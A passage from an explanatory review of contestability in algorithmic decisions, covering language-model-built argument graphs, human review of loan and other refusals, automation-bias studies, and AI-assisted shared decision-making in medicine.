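A false entry should not be in the graph. After the rebuttal, the default still counts against the applicant with a strength of 0.08, although it was never hers. If the bank deletes it, her claim rises to 0.65. Argument graphs are more useful when the facts are true and people disagree about their importance. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) addresses such disagreements by adjusting the weights of the arrows. An applicant who admits to an old default could argue that it has little bearing on whether she will repay now. If the arrow from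 the default had a weight of 0.3, the attack would have a strength of only 0.24, and her claim would end at 0.53 without a rebuttal.

### Language models that draw the graph

Until recently, somebody had to write the arguments and draw the arrows by hand. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, argue that large language models can do this work because they handle ordinary text well, while the formal graph lets people challenge and revise the reasoning. In the ArgLLM method, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a base score, and a rule such as DF-QuAD calculates the result. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes an interactive version in which people can add their own arguments. The program still gets the base scores by simply asking the language model for them.

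Han and colleagues tested ArgLLM on six collections of debates, including arguments before the US Supreme Court and discussions about deleting Wikipedia articles. The task was to judge the outcome from the text, for example which side had won. They compared it with a language model answering directly, with a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and with their own method, Qnt-Arg:

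| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two levels of arguments | 64.6% |
| Language model alone | 74.4% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels of arguments | 78.4% |

Adding an argument graph as ArgLLM does therefore made the answers considerably worse. Qnt-Arg does better partly because it writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. It also starts the claim at the decision model's estimate instead of a neutral 0.5, and accuracy fell when Han and colleagues removed that estimate. The graph added only 1.4 percentage points to what the decision model achieved alone.

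This is a problem for anyone who wants to contest a decision, because the starting estimate comes with no reasons to dispute. If a model had given the loan applicant's claim a starting estimate of 0.2, her successful rebuttal would have raised it only to 0.38, and she would have lost. The tests also measured who won a debate, and the winner isn't always right. Nobody in the tests was contesting a decision about themselves.

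In ArgEval, a system by Dejl and colleagues, a language model instead reads the official guidelines in advance and builds one general graph for each possible decision. Every argument has a condition. In their example, on an aggressive brain tumour called glioblastoma, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain with an essential function, or if the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of daily functioning. For each patient, the program drops the arguments whose conditions are not met and calculates the rest. On nine treatment options, ArgEval performed competitively with a reasoning model while using a fraction of the computation.

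Correcting ArgEval's graph after a single case substantially improved its performance, because the correction applies to every later case that meets the same conditions. Dejl and colleagues call this *global* contestability, as opposed to *local* contestability, where a correction affects only one case. Global contestability could spare later applicants from having to contest the same mistake. But one person's successful objection also changes decisions about strangers, who had no say in it and may be worse off as a result. A bank could not sensibly let each applicant edit the shared scores, so someone would have to approve the changes.

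Dejl and colleagues describe the graph as a faithful explanation because the program calculates its recommendation from it. But the graph explains only how the program gets from the base scores to the recommendation, not why the language model gave the default a base score of 0.8 rather than 0.5. And if the bank refused the loan using an ordinary credit-scoring model, a graph that a language model drew up afterwards would not explain the refusal.

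### Why the bank built it that way

To argue with a decision, people also need to know the reasons for it. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, follows Henin and Le Métayer in separating explanation from justification. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high relative to her income. That is the explanation, and she can dispute it by showing that the bank has the wrong figures. The justification is that the loan would break the bank's responsible lending policy and leave her with debt she could not afford. She needs a different kind of argument to dispute the justification, perhaps that a fair lending norm should override the policy.

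Many of the choices a bank needs to justify to a loan applicant were made long before she applied. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) propose *process-centric explanations*, which give the reasons for the choices people made while developing and introducing a system. A data-centric explanation might list the credit records the bank used to train its model. A process-centric one would also explain why the bank chose those records, whom they leave out and what harm this might do. Process-centric explanations are meant for decision subjects or their lawyers, whereas most existing documentation is for developers. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that people who contest a decision need the rationale for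 the system as well as a description of it.

The applicant with the rent receipts would benefit most. If the bank told her it had left out rent because few applicants could document it, she could reply that she has receipts. If the bank told her that rent payments did not predict loan repayment, she would know that her receipts were unlikely to help.

It is uncertain whether banks could write such explanations. Yurrita and colleagues point out that data scientists often do not notice that they are making debatable choices, for instance when they delete unusual records. Teams negotiate what a system should predict, and they need to record those negotiations in ways that non-engineers can follow. Their employers would also have to give them time and incentives to do so. The proposal comes from a vision paper, which leaves open how to test whether process-centric explanations help anyone contest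 a decision. An organisation would also be describing its own motives, and it has good reason to make them sound better than they were.

### Who settles the argument

Diakopoulos divides an idealised challenge into six stages:

1. A person learns of a harmful decision.
2. She may ask for an explanation of it.
3. She considers whether a challenge is worthwhile.
4. She argues for a change, using her own information.
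5. The other side may offer a justification in reply.
6. Somebody resolves the dispute, for or against her.

Citing research by Pi and others on dozens of cases, Diakopoulos lists what operators do in real disputes instead of answering: they deny responsibility, play down the harm, withhold information, blame their staff, or concede a little to gain time. A tool for exchanging arguments has no effect on an operator who can ignore it, so people affected by a decision also need a court, regulator or other body with the power to demand a reply.

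Challenges like these depend on both facts and norms, and Diakopoulos holds that an AI system can't settle them itself and shouldn't try. "Can't" seems too strong for many questions of fact. For example, a program that compared dates of birth could catch the false default. AI systems can also predict fairly well how human judges will rule. Han and colleagues found that a majority vote among five answers from a language model correctly identified whether the petitioner had won at the Supreme Court in 83.6% of cases, although some of those outcomes may have been in the model's training data.

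The "shouldn't" claim is easier to defend. In the worked graph, the base scores and the choice of rule determined which side won. If the bank's system supplies both, the bank is judging a complaint against itself. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which concerns AI-generated descriptions of data, suggests that a separate model could score the arguments, so that their author does not also assess them. This would help, unless the bank also chose and configured that model. The paper also cautions that its arithmetic checks establish numerical stability, not the validity of a decision.

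The main counterargument is what Cox (2026) calls the Better Decision Argument, which holds that people have a right to a better decision but not to a human one. An AI referee would then be fairer than human reviewers if it reversed more of the wrong refusals and fewer of the right ones. The argument is strong for disputes with a checkable answer, and a bank could test it on files with planted mistakes. It is much weaker when an applicant argues that parental leave should not count against her. She and the bank then disagree about what would make a decision better, so somebody has to choose between their standards and be accountable for the choice.

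Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that arbitration awards made by an AI system without human involvement are unenforceable under the current Federal Arbitration Act, the main American arbitration statute. Gradoni, in *Rhetorical Machines for Human Rights-Based Adjudication*, argues that generative AI can imitate the rhetoric of human rights rulings well enough to help human adjudicators with very large caseloads, such as disputes over online content. But if a system can write a persuasive ruling for either side, a busy adjudicator may sign whichever one it drafts. It would be safer for the system to rerun the corrected file and set out both sides' arguments, while a person who wasn't involved in the original decision judges whether the letter is genuine and how much an old default should count.

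## What makes human review meaningful

A reviewer who judges whether the other lender's letter is genuine can help the applicant only if the reviewer is free to act on that judgement. Organisations often promise "human oversight" or "a human in the loop" without saying what the human may do. These phrases refer to three different jobs.

An *overseer* monitors a system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an employer whose system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 and may underrate some people or groups. An overseer could compare scores across groups and have the system changed or switched off. An *approver* looks at the system's output in one case before the decision is final, like the loan officer who signs a refusal. A *reviewer* reconsiders a decision after someone challenges it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes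 in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same distinctions.

The overseer needs error rates from thousands of cases and may never open a file. The reviewer needs one applicant's file and whatever that applicant has sent, whereas the approver has the file but has usually heard nothing from the applicant. A bank therefore can't answer the woman with the namesake by pointing out that an officer approved her refusal and a committee monitors the model. Most experiments on how people handle AI output put participants in the approver's position, so their results apply only indirectly to appeals.

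### What a reviewer needs

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) reports that European data protection guidelines treat human involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider information besides the automated result.

The reviewer needs the record and any new evidence. In its guidance, the Dutch data protection authority asks assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). This matters most to the applicant with the rent receipts.

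The reviewer also needs time. Charlotte Barot, an analyst at the French data protection authority, reviewed the research on human supervision in a three-part series. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, Barot (2024) reports that people with very little time to decide tend to follow the algorithm closely.

Competence means knowing about lending and about where the system tends to go wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people on cases the system is known to have got wrong. Barot describes similar experiments by Mozannar and colleagues, who showed users of a question-answering system examples where it was confident and right, confident and wrong, or unsure. Users with this training were better at deciding when to rely on the system.

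Finally, the reviewer should be independent of the first decision. Otherwise she has to admit her own mistake, or her manager's, to help the applicant. Even an independent reviewer may be swayed if she reads the first decision before forming her own view. Barot recounts a study by Gaube and colleagues, who gave doctors advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, although humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors thought less of the "AI" advice, but bad advice made diagnoses worse whatever its label. People may lean towards whichever answer they see first. If so, a reviewer who starts by reading the loan officer's refusal runs the same risk as one who starts with the score.

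These conditions don't substitute for one another. A reviewer with unlimited time and no authority can only write a sympathetic letter.

### A reviewer who sees only the score

Suppose the bank sends appeals to a senior employee who can reverse any refusal but sees only the score of 0.56 and the threshold of 0.60. Barot points out that to assess a numerical score, a person would usually have to reproduce the inference behind it. This reviewer can't, so she has to rely on intuition or her general opinion of the system.

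Among applicants with the same score, she cannot tell wrong refusals from right ones, so she reverses both at the same rate. In the earlier notation, *s* equals *f*, and the condition for review to reduce errors, *sW* > *fR*, becomes

*W* > *R*.

Her review helps only if more than half of the refusals under appeal are wrong. With the invented figures used earlier, 80 mistaken refusals and 120 sound ones, reversing one in ten at random would correct eight mistakes and introduce twelve. If most refusals at 0.56 were wrong, the bank should lower its threshold instead of relying on her guesses.

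Barot gives the example of SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. A bank employee formally made each lending decision, but according to Barot, employees never contested the score. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the score itself as a fully automated decision.

### A reviewer who must justify every departure

Another bank gives its reviewers the whole file and the applicant's letter. A reviewer can uphold a refusal by clicking a button, but to reverse one she has to write a justification and get a manager to sign it. If she has 12 minutes for each appeal and a justification takes 36, every reversal uses the time for three other appeals.

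A reviewer who overrides the system also takes a personal risk. Barot notes that when an organisation attributes a decision to the algorithm, departing from its recommendation can seem risky to the reviewer, which encourages her to accept it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a condition of real authority that overriding the system does not harm the reviewer's career, for instance through targets for the number of cases handled.

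But the bank has a good reason to want justifications, because a reviewer who acts on hunches can harm applicants as well as the bank. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 15 service-sector firms, where managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test tended to make worse hires.

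A demanding procedure doesn't always prevent good overrides. At an American child-protection hotline, staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool's recommendation, but they still went against it more often when the score on their screen was wrong.

The second bank's procedure is flawed because it requires a reason for only one of the two answers. The bank could ask for a few sentences either way, so that a reviewer who upholds a refusal has to say why the applicant's evidence does not change it. That would give applicants the reply that Sarra thinks they are owed, and both outcomes would take the reviewer about the same effort. An approver who follows the system may have no evidence against its decision, but a reviewer has the applicant's objection and should have to address it.

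### Following the system too often

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice without good reason.

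In a breast-screening experiment, experience reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

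Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), looked at hiring. They had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, with four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Since sensible participants picked three of the four qualified candidates, they had to favour one group. The researchers then added simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias. For high-status jobs, the results were as follows:

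| AI recommendations | Probability of choosing more White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no AI.

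The researchers chose qualified candidates of similar quality, so participants lost little by following the AI. The experiment shows how easily a recommendation can decide a close choice, but not that people would follow the AI against good evidence, such as a letter proving that a debt belongs to someone else. Still, many disputed decisions are close, and an approver who lets the system decide all of them will pass on any bias it has.

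Other studies find less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the side the AI's estimate was on. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, so the automation bias rate was about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

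The 7% can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or agreed with the expert. The radiologists' 19.8% and 45.5% cover only cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Another difference is that the pathologists had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. A bank's trained reviewers may therefore be less prone to it, though the radiologists who showed it were experts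 reading real mammograms.

### Rejecting it for the wrong reasons

Gaudeul and colleagues, who work mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a larger experiment with people who hire and lend for a living. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI systems to predict how well each person had done. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" AI left out the last two.

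In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. They earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. Some had no AI, and the rest saw grades from one of the two versions. The researchers told those who saw grades which version they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

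The warning made no difference to how closely participants followed the grades. They did not follow either version very closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. (The systems had trained on the same 528 people whom they graded, which probably made them look better than they would on strangers.)

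The generic AI still influenced their choices. Professionals without an AI somewhat favoured women, but those with the fair AI did not. Those with the generic AI, which strongly preferred men, discriminated against women. The generic AI also pushed them towards German applicants. Participants' own preferences for a gender or nationality affected their choices to about the same extent with or without an AI. So people can ignore a system most of the time and still pick up some of its bias in addition to their own.

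Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. Participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something, received advice, and could then change their answer. Automation bias occurred at rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. Barot suggests that seeing an algorithm make mistakes is one cause of aversion to its advice. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen such mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when the humans made up to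 twice as many errors.

Rejecting the system's advice can also hurt particular groups. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites work by Stevenson and Doleac in which defendants' age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. But the review also reports that some judges outperform the algorithm. In child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that combining an algorithm with human discretion can improve both efficiency and equity, and suggests that humans may have information the algorithm lacks.

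All this supports giving reviewers new information and controlling the order in which they see it. Barot compares five arrangements and prefers two for human oversight. In one, the person forms a view before seeing the system's suggestion. In the other, the person and the system decide separately, and a third party settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing whose answer is whose. A reviewer at the bank could read the applicant's letter and supporting documents and write down a provisional answer before looking at the score and the officer's refusal. Barot warns that people who have made up their minds may dismiss the system's suggestion, so the bank should also ask the reviewer to explain any remaining disagreement.

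Reviewers may need most help with middling scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle. A caseworker can reasonably disregard a middling score if the other facts are clear, but a bank's threshold turns a score of 0.56 into a refusal.

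### How decision subjects see the human

People affected by a decision rarely see any of this. At most, they know that a human took part. The 2025 study by Yurrita and colleagues examined what people infer from that.

Its first part drew on the 21 interviews about holiday rentals described earlier. The researchers showed the interviewees Amsterdam's proposed system for ranking reports of illegal holiday rentals, which the city had not put into use. They sorted the answers using a standard model of trustworthiness with three parts: *ability* (the skills to do the job), *benevolence* (goodwill towards the person) and *integrity* (acceptable principles).

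Nineteen of the 21 participants judged ability by whether a human worked with the AI. Many thought the AI would be good at the initial screening, and eight expected civil servants to catch its errors. Thirteen also judged benevolence this way, since a person could listen to them and understand their circumstances. Twenty judged integrity by the type of model. They wanted to know which rule they had broken, and one objected that a small flat and a neighbour's complaint proved nothing. Nine also cared where the data came from, and some of them disliked the use of cameras.

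The second part tested these ideas on 223 people from an online panel. Each read one of eight versions of a story about a city looking for illegal rentals. The researchers varied three things:

- The AI either sent warning letters itself or flagged properties for a civil servant, who evaluated the output and decided.
- The model either calculated a probability or checked whether the property met certain conditions.
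- The data came either from public registers or from doorbell and street cameras.

Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and the fairness of the process, from −3 to 3. Only the presence of the civil servant had a clear effect of its own:

| Rating | Share of variation explained by the civil servant's presence | Change in fairness rating per extra point |
|---|---|---|
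| Ability | 32% | +0.42 |
| Benevolence | 18% | No significant change |
| Integrity | 24% | +0.63 |

All three ratings were higher with a civil servant, though the researchers had not planned the integrity test in advance. The average benevolence rating was still negative, at −0.49 with a civil servant and −1.68 without one. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that people expect little goodwill from a public authority they cannot avoid, or that they found the warning letter too harsh.

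Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a detectable effect on integrity by itself, although the interviewees had said a lot about both. There was some sign of a combined effect (*p* = 0.04), with the appeal of clear rules depending on where the data came from. This test was also unplanned, and its result would not have met the stricter cut-off of 0.007 that the researchers used for planned tests. People who agreed with the city's rental policy saw the decision-maker as having slightly more integrity, which in turn led them to see the process as fairer. A survey about reviewers may therefore partly measure what people think of the policy.

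The civil servant raised fairness ratings by 1.25 points. Separate analyses attributed 1.40 points to greater perceived ability and 1.23 to greater perceived integrity. These effects must overlap heavily, because they add up to more than twice the total. Participants gave all their ratings in one sitting, so judging the process fair may have led them to see the decision-maker as able and honest, rather than the reverse.

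Human oversight had made no detectable difference in the experiment about Kim's loan. Yurrita and colleagues think this may be because Kim's bank employee only supervised the system (supervisory control), whereas the civil servant in the new experiment took the system's advice and made the final decision (advisory control). This explanation is plausible, but the new experiment did not include a supervisory version. The civil servant was also an approver rather than a reviewer, because nobody in the story challenged a letter.

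Participants read that a human would evaluate the AI's output, and they believed it. They had no way to check the civil servant's ability, so they would have given the same ratings to one who agreed with every flag.

### Blame and measurement

Human review can make a bad system look better than it is. Levitina calls one version of this "compliance washing", where an organisation satisfies the rules on paper without protecting anybody. She adds that some organisations may cite a human's involvement to argue that a decision is not automated in the legal sense, and then tell people less about the system. In that case, a token reviewer leaves the person affected worse off than an openly automated decision would.

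The reviewer may suffer too. If she has four minutes per appeal and fails to notice that the default was a namesake's, the bank can say that a trained employee considered the case, even though she did not choose the model, the threshold or the time limit. Barot observes that a person's responsibility grows with her discretion, and concludes that the system's designer and the organisation using it must share responsibility for the decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), an editorial introducing a collection of articles on the subject, also asks what accountability and liability come with human decisions, and whether people have enough time and information to make them.

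The usual reply is that organisations can test human review like any other part of the process. Levitina wants them to set standards for reviewers and continuously assess their performance. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that organisations should use human monitors only where they have shown that monitoring prevents harm in the case at hand, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for the law to require such tests. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people working alone, people with an AI prediction, and people with a prediction and the evidence for it. It also recommends checking whether people defer to the prediction more for some groups than for others.

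A reversal rate doesn't show whether a reviewer reverses the right decisions. A reviewer who reverses a random tenth of refusals has the same rate as one who reverses exactly the tenth that are wrong. To tell them apart, the bank has to plant errors in files, as suggested earlier, and mix those files into the ordinary workload so that reviewers don't take special care. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Narrowing that to about five points either way takes around 370 planted errors, which is feasible for a whole department but hardly for each reviewer. The bank also has to repeat the tests, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back.

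Planted errors don't help with disputes that have no checkable answer, such as the one about parental leave. In these disputes, an auditor can check whether the reviewer had the power to make an exception and whether she answered the applicant's argument. Outsiders have to judge whether her answer was good.

Testing helps settle who is to blame. Suppose the bank learns that reviewers with four minutes per appeal catch a fifth of the planted errors, while those with 20 minutes catch most. If it keeps the four-minute limit, it has chosen to miss errors that a longer review would catch, and it can no longer blame them on a careless employee.

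## Deciding together with the person affected

Even the best reviewer starts work only after the refusal. If the loan officer had phoned the woman with the namesake before deciding, she might have had nothing to appeal. In a *shared decision process*, the decision subject contributes facts, preferences or consent before the decision is final.

### Five degrees of sharing

A bank that tells an applicant how it scores people shares very little with her, while a surgeon who cannot operate without her signature shares a good deal. It helps to separate five degrees, because they differ in who gets their way when the two sides disagree:

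| Degree | AI system | Decision-maker | Decision subject | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Produces an output | Explains beforehand what part the output will play | Asks questions | The decision-maker |
| Supplying facts | Runs on her record, and again after corrections | Checks what she sends | Corrects the record or adds to it | The decision-maker |
| Stating preferences | Predicts what may follow from each option | Takes her priorities into account | Explains which results matter most to her | The decision-maker |
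| Choosing among options | Estimates the benefits and risks of each option | Decides which options to offer | Picks one | The decision subject, within what is on offer |
| Holding a veto | May recommend a course of action | Proposes it | Accepts or refuses | The decision subject, but only to stop the proposal |

A loan applicant can give the bank facts, such as ten years of rent receipts, though the bank may reply that rent doesn't predict repayment. She can also state a preference, such as being willing to accept a smaller loan. If the bank offers 10,000 over three years or 15,000 with a guarantor, she chooses between them. She can veto any loan by not signing, but that doesn't help her if she wants the bank to approve one. A veto protects people from having something done to them, such as an operation.

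People can also have one degree of sharing without another. For example, a patient who signs a consent form without hearing about the alternatives can veto the treatment but doesn't know enough to use that veto well.

### Shared decision-making in medicine

Medicine has the most developed practice of deciding together with the person affected. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis et al., 2026) describes *shared decision-making* as a process in which patient and clinician acknowledge that there is a decision to make, weigh what each reasonable option would mean for the patient, and choose a plan that fits what she wants once she understands the options. This process suits *preference-sensitive* decisions, where several options are medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient cares about.

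The patient contributes her goals, her tolerance of risk and the practical limits of her life. The clinician works out which options are appropriate and takes responsibility for the recommendation. An AI system may estimate outcomes, rank options or summarise the record. If patient and clinician can't agree, a competent adult can generally refuse an operation but can't make a surgeon perform one he thinks is wrong for her.

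Most patients seem to want to make or share decisions about their treatment. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people with failing kidney transplants who should choose their next treatment. About 48% wanted to make the final choice themselves, 44% wanted to share responsibility with the doctor, and 8% wanted the doctor to decide after considering their opinion. Nobody wanted to leave everything to the doctor. In practice, doctors led the decisions slightly more than patients wanted.

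An AI prediction estimates what would happen, not how much the patient would mind, so it can't replace her part in the decision. Suppose a system predicts that surgery would probably relieve a woman's knee pain, but she looks after a disabled husband and can't spend weeks recovering. She could sensibly decline without disputing the prediction. Some systems try to predict preferences too. Di Palma and colleagues cite a review of 67 studies on AI and patient values, in which few applications helped patients work out their own priorities. They argue that an inferred preference must not replace the patient's current account while she can still give one. This seems right even if the inference is usually accurate, because asking her takes little effort and she may have changed her mind. Their proposed framework still needs testing in clinics.

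### An AI-enabled decision aid for arthritic knees

Few studies have tested whether AI improves shared decisions. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for collaborative care planning*, a systematic review, screened 622 articles in March 2024 and kept 39, some of which were only protocols. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reported an early randomised trial that analysed data from 129 patients with advanced knee osteoarthritis who were considering a knee replacement.

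Every patient received educational material. Those in the intervention group also rated how much pain relief they wanted, how committed they were to recovering from surgery, and how much surgical risk they would accept. They then got a personal report with a machine learning model's estimates of the benefits and complications of a replacement. The surgeon received the report at the same time and went through it with them.

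Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, tested the tool again with 201 patients at a clinic of the same medical school. The two trials compare as follows:

| Measure | 2021, with tool | 2021, education only | 2025, with tool | 2025, education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision process (0–100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
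| Patients giving less than full marks for shared decision-making | 12% | 47% | 32% | 41% |
| Knee function at last follow-up (0–100) | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Patients who had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |

In both trials, the tool raised the decision process score, which covers whether the clinic offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons, and asked what the patient wanted. In the 2025 trial, patients with the tool also felt less regret after six to nine months, and 91% of them got the treatment they had chosen, compared with 76% of patients without it. Consultations were not significantly longer, and the number of patients who had surgery did not differ significantly in either trial.

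The scores for shared decision-making come from a short survey about how hard the clinic tried to explain things, listen, and include what mattered to the patient. The difference was large in the 2021 trial, but in the 2025 trial it was small enough that chance could easily explain it. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the decision process score is a more direct measure for this purpose. They had made it the main outcome of both trials, so they didn't choose it in response to the survey results. Still, the evidence on whether patients felt more involved is mixed, with one positive trial and one larger trial without a clear effect.

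Patients who received only education in 2025 also rated the decision process higher (71.4) than patients who had the tool did in 2021 (68.9). Something other than the tool, perhaps the surgeons' habits or the mix of patients, seems to matter about as much as the tool does. The surgeons also knew which patients had the tool and may have tried harder with them.

Better choices can't easily explain the difference in knee function in 2025, which was about 22 points. Roughly ten more patients in every 100 had a knee replacement in the group with the tool. Even if each operation added 40 points, that would account for only four of the 22. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients became more engaged and kept to their treatment plans. That may be true, but one consultation rarely has such a large effect, and another clinic should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the result.

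It's also unclear how much the AI contributed. The intervention groups got both the questions about preferences and the predictions, so neither trial can separate the two, and a paper questionnaire about priorities might have had much of the same effect. The model predicts the results of a replacement but not of physical therapy or injections, so patients saw personal estimates for only one of their options. Two of the researchers helped develop the tool. They report no personal financial interest in it, though their university has a royalty agreement with the company behind it.

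### A risk score that doctors rarely opened

The transplant trial by Osmanodja and colleagues tested a much lighter intervention. The researchers put a model's estimate of the risk that the transplanted kidney would fail within a year into the electronic records of half of their 76 patients, where the doctor could open it with one click. When a transplanted kidney begins to fail, the patient may have to choose between dialysis, another transplant and palliative care. Discussing these options early gives the patient time to prepare.

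Over 12 months, 14 of the 36 patients in that group recalled a conversation about treatment after transplant failure, compared with 16 of the 40 others. Poor predictions don't explain the similar results, because given one patient whose transplant failed within the year and one whose didn't, the model ranked the first as riskier about 92% of the time. But only one doctor reported always using the score, and the rest used it in 30% of visits or fewer. They mentioned that they lacked time, that the score was in a separate tab, and that it had no immediate consequence for treatment.

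The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Osmanodja and colleagues had planned for conversations with 10% to 15% of the control group, but 40% had one. Still, the contrast with the knee trials is suggestive, because there the patient held the report and the surgeon had to discuss it with her. A patient can't respond to a score that only the doctor can see and seldom opens.

### Children, parents and clinicians

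Sharing a decision is harder when there are three parties. Three papers from 2026 are about children with chronic kidney disease, their parents or other caregivers, and the clinicians who treat them. None of the papers involved a working system.

For *Co-designing for the Triad*, Chung, Snyder and colleagues (2026) held seven online workshops with six patients aged 13 to 17, six caregivers and seven health professionals. They kept the groups apart to reduce power imbalances. Participants commented on a storyboard about a fictional family and then invented a "magical tool" to help. Some clinicians had thought quiet teenagers were not interested, but patients and caregivers said the teenagers were quiet because of fear and the amount of information in a first appointment. One patient wanted to see the medical team alone, and one caregiver admitted to always having spoken for their child.

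The tools they sketched included a simulation for rehearsing a conversation with the doctor, a way to ask questions anonymously, and an app in which the child rates recipes and the parent sees the ratings. These would help a child supply facts and state preferences but would not change who decides.

Chung, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Perspectives of Patients, Caregivers and Clinicians towards Emerging Collaborative-decision Making Technologies*, collected reactions to a data dashboard, a virtual reality simulator and an AI voice assistant, all of which existed only as descriptions and AI-generated mock-ups. Caregivers were the most open to them. One patient worried that the AI would confuse her illness with somebody else's, and a clinician objected that such systems make things up. The fear of invented answers is reasonable, but reactions to a mock-up are weak evidence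 of whether people would use the real thing.

The third paper, *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026), proposes an AI system for cases like that of Alex, an imagined 16-year-old whose doctor puts him on a strict low-salt diet. He agrees in the clinic, then eats chips with his friends and plays it down at home, while his parent asks a general chatbot for meal plans that don't suit the family. The system would help Alex log his meals and describe when the diet is hardest, then show everyone the trade-offs at the next appointment. It would preserve Alex's agency while leaving authority over the decision with the clinician.

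Alex might accept somewhat higher blood pressure in return for lunch with his friends, while his parent and doctor would not, and the paper leaves conflicts like this to future research. The proposal could even weaken his position, because a meal log that everyone can see would give his parent evidence of lapses that are now private. At present he has an informal veto, since nobody can supervise his lunch. A designer who wants him to log his meals truthfully would probably have to let him choose what his parent sees.

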